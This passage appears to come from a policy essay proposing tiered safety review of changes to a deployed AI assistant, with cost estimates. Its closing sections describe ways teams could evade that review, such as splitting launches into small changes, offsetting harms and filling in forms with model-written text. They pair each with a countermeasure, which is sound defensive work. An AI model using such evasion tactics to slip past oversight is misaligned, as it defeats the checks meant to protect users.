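| Correcting a typo on the settings page | Ordinary release | The model never receives this text | The software check |
| Adding a line to the system prompt that asks for shorter answers | Short review | The model's input changes, but all six answers are "no" | Tests of whether short answers drop safety warnings |
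| Retraining the model on recent data with the same reward signals | Planned update | An approved plan covers it | Every test in the plan, with memory and each persona switched on |
| Turning memory on by default | Full review | It affects people who did not choose it, and harm may be slow | A year of simulated use, then a long comparison between users |
| Adding a voice to an existing speech model | Short review | Users choose it, and earlier reviews covered this kind of feature | Accent and safety tests, and a listening test for resemblance to real people |
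| Launching a companion persona | Full review | Dependence can be slow and private | Tests with simulated lonely and young users, and limits on intimacy |
| Opening a feature to teenagers | Full review | The users are a new group | Tests with teenage users' typical questions, and a check on how well the company can tell ages |
| Correcting a wrong crisis-line number on a Saturday night | Emergency change | Waiting until Monday could cost a life | A check that the new number works in the right country |

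Small differences can affect how much review a change needs. The same typo in the system prompt would need a short review, or a plan that covers spelling corrections, because fixing it alters what the model receives. An added instruction not to worry about causing offence would need a full review because it weakens a safeguard. A model retrained with a new reward signal, as in OpenAI's April 2025 update, would also need a full review, as would a new voice that sounded like a child or was flirtatious.

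The software check can catch the change for teenagers only if the company stores the assistant's intended users as a setting and treats that setting like any other part of it.

### What it would cost

Suppose that each month a company makes about 2,000 ordinary releases and 87 changes that affect the assistant, and that a full review takes five people 16 hours each. The table counts only the reviewers' time, not that of the engineers who run the tests or the colleagues who read each other's code.

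| Work | Number a month | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audits of ordinary releases (2%) | 40 | 0.25 | 10 |
| Planned updates | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Short reviews | 60 | 2 | 120 |
| Full reviews | 4 | 80 | 320 |
| Emergency changes, including the later review | 3 | 7 | 21 |
| Writing or renewing a plan | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| Comparing the assistant with the baseline | 1 | 24 | 24 |
| **Total** | | | **555** |

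If each reviewer has 120 hours a month for this work after meetings and holidays, the company needs about five reviewers (555 ÷ 120). A large AI company could easily afford that.

The four full reviews take up most of the time, so the total depends heavily on how many changes need a full review and how long each one takes.

| If instead... | Hours a month | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| each full review takes six working weeks (240 hours) | 1,195 | 10 |
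| engineers propose 40 features a month that need a full review | 3,435 | 29 |
| the company sends all 60 short reviews to a full review | 5,235 | 44 |

The first row may be closer to the truth, since each of Google's hazard analyses takes weeks of engineering time. The second row shows what happens if AI lets a team propose two major features every working day. The company could hire more reviewers, but it might do better to send only the most promising features for review. The last row shows why plants that require a HAZOP for every change end up with a backlog.

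Waiting time matters as well as hours of work. A short review can fit into a day, but a full review might take two or three weeks. That wait is tolerable for a companion persona but not for a repair, which is why the emergency route exists.

### How people could get round it

A team in a hurry could split a launch into changes small enough for a short review. It might introduce a companion persona by giving the assistant a warmer tone in March, having it ask about the user's day in April and adding a pet name in May. Under the NRC's manual, operators should evaluate changes separately unless they depend on each other, which would help this team avoid a fuller review. An assistant's reviewers should instead treat changes as one if they serve the same goal, or if they affect the same behaviour within three months.

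That rule relies on somebody noticing the connection. The monthly comparison is a second defence because it shows the combined effect of the changes, whatever the team intended. Tests of single changes often miss small increases. If an assistant flatters 5% of 500 simulated users, the margin of error is about 1.9 percentage points, so a half-point increase would be too small to distinguish from sampling error. Measuring the rate to within half a point would take about 7,300 conversations. Ten such increases would add up to five points, which a test of 500 conversations would probably detect.

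Teams can also bundle a harmful change with a helpful one so that the average stays the same. The NRC's ban on offsetting deals with this. Reviewers should apply the limit to each harm separately, so that better answers about medicine cannot offset more flattery.

It is harder for a team to label its own change minor when software and a screener from another team choose the review route. But the software will have gaps. At xAI, for example, an update to other code brought old instructions back into Grok's input. Random audits find misclassified changes slowly. If 1% of ordinary releases are in the wrong category, auditing 40 a month gives a 33% chance of finding at least one in the first month and a 91% chance within six months. Auditors should therefore draw more of their sample from releases that change the code handling users' messages.

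The hardest abuse to prevent may be filling in the form without assessing the change. The NRC's requirement for written reasons made more sense when writing them took effort. A language model can now write a convincing paragraph for every answer in seconds, and a busy reviewer can ask another model to summarize it. The form should therefore contain test results that a second person can reproduce. The company could also add a few deliberately hazardous change requests to the queue each quarter, without any risk of releasing them, and count how many the reviewers stop.

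Managers could abuse the emergency route too. Each month, the company should publish internally how many emergency changes it made and how many are overdue for their later review. A team with an overdue review should lose access to the route until it completes that review.

Finally, a company under pressure can rewrite the procedure. *Silent Revision* (2026) studies undisclosed changes to AI developers' published safety frameworks. In one example, the earlier version ruled out releasing a model externally if it reached a "high" risk threshold, while the later version allowed deployment if safeguards reduced the risk. The later rule may be reasonable, but outsiders can judge the change only if they know about it. Any change to the screening questions, the limits or the right to refuse should go through a full review, and the company should publish the old and new versions side by side.
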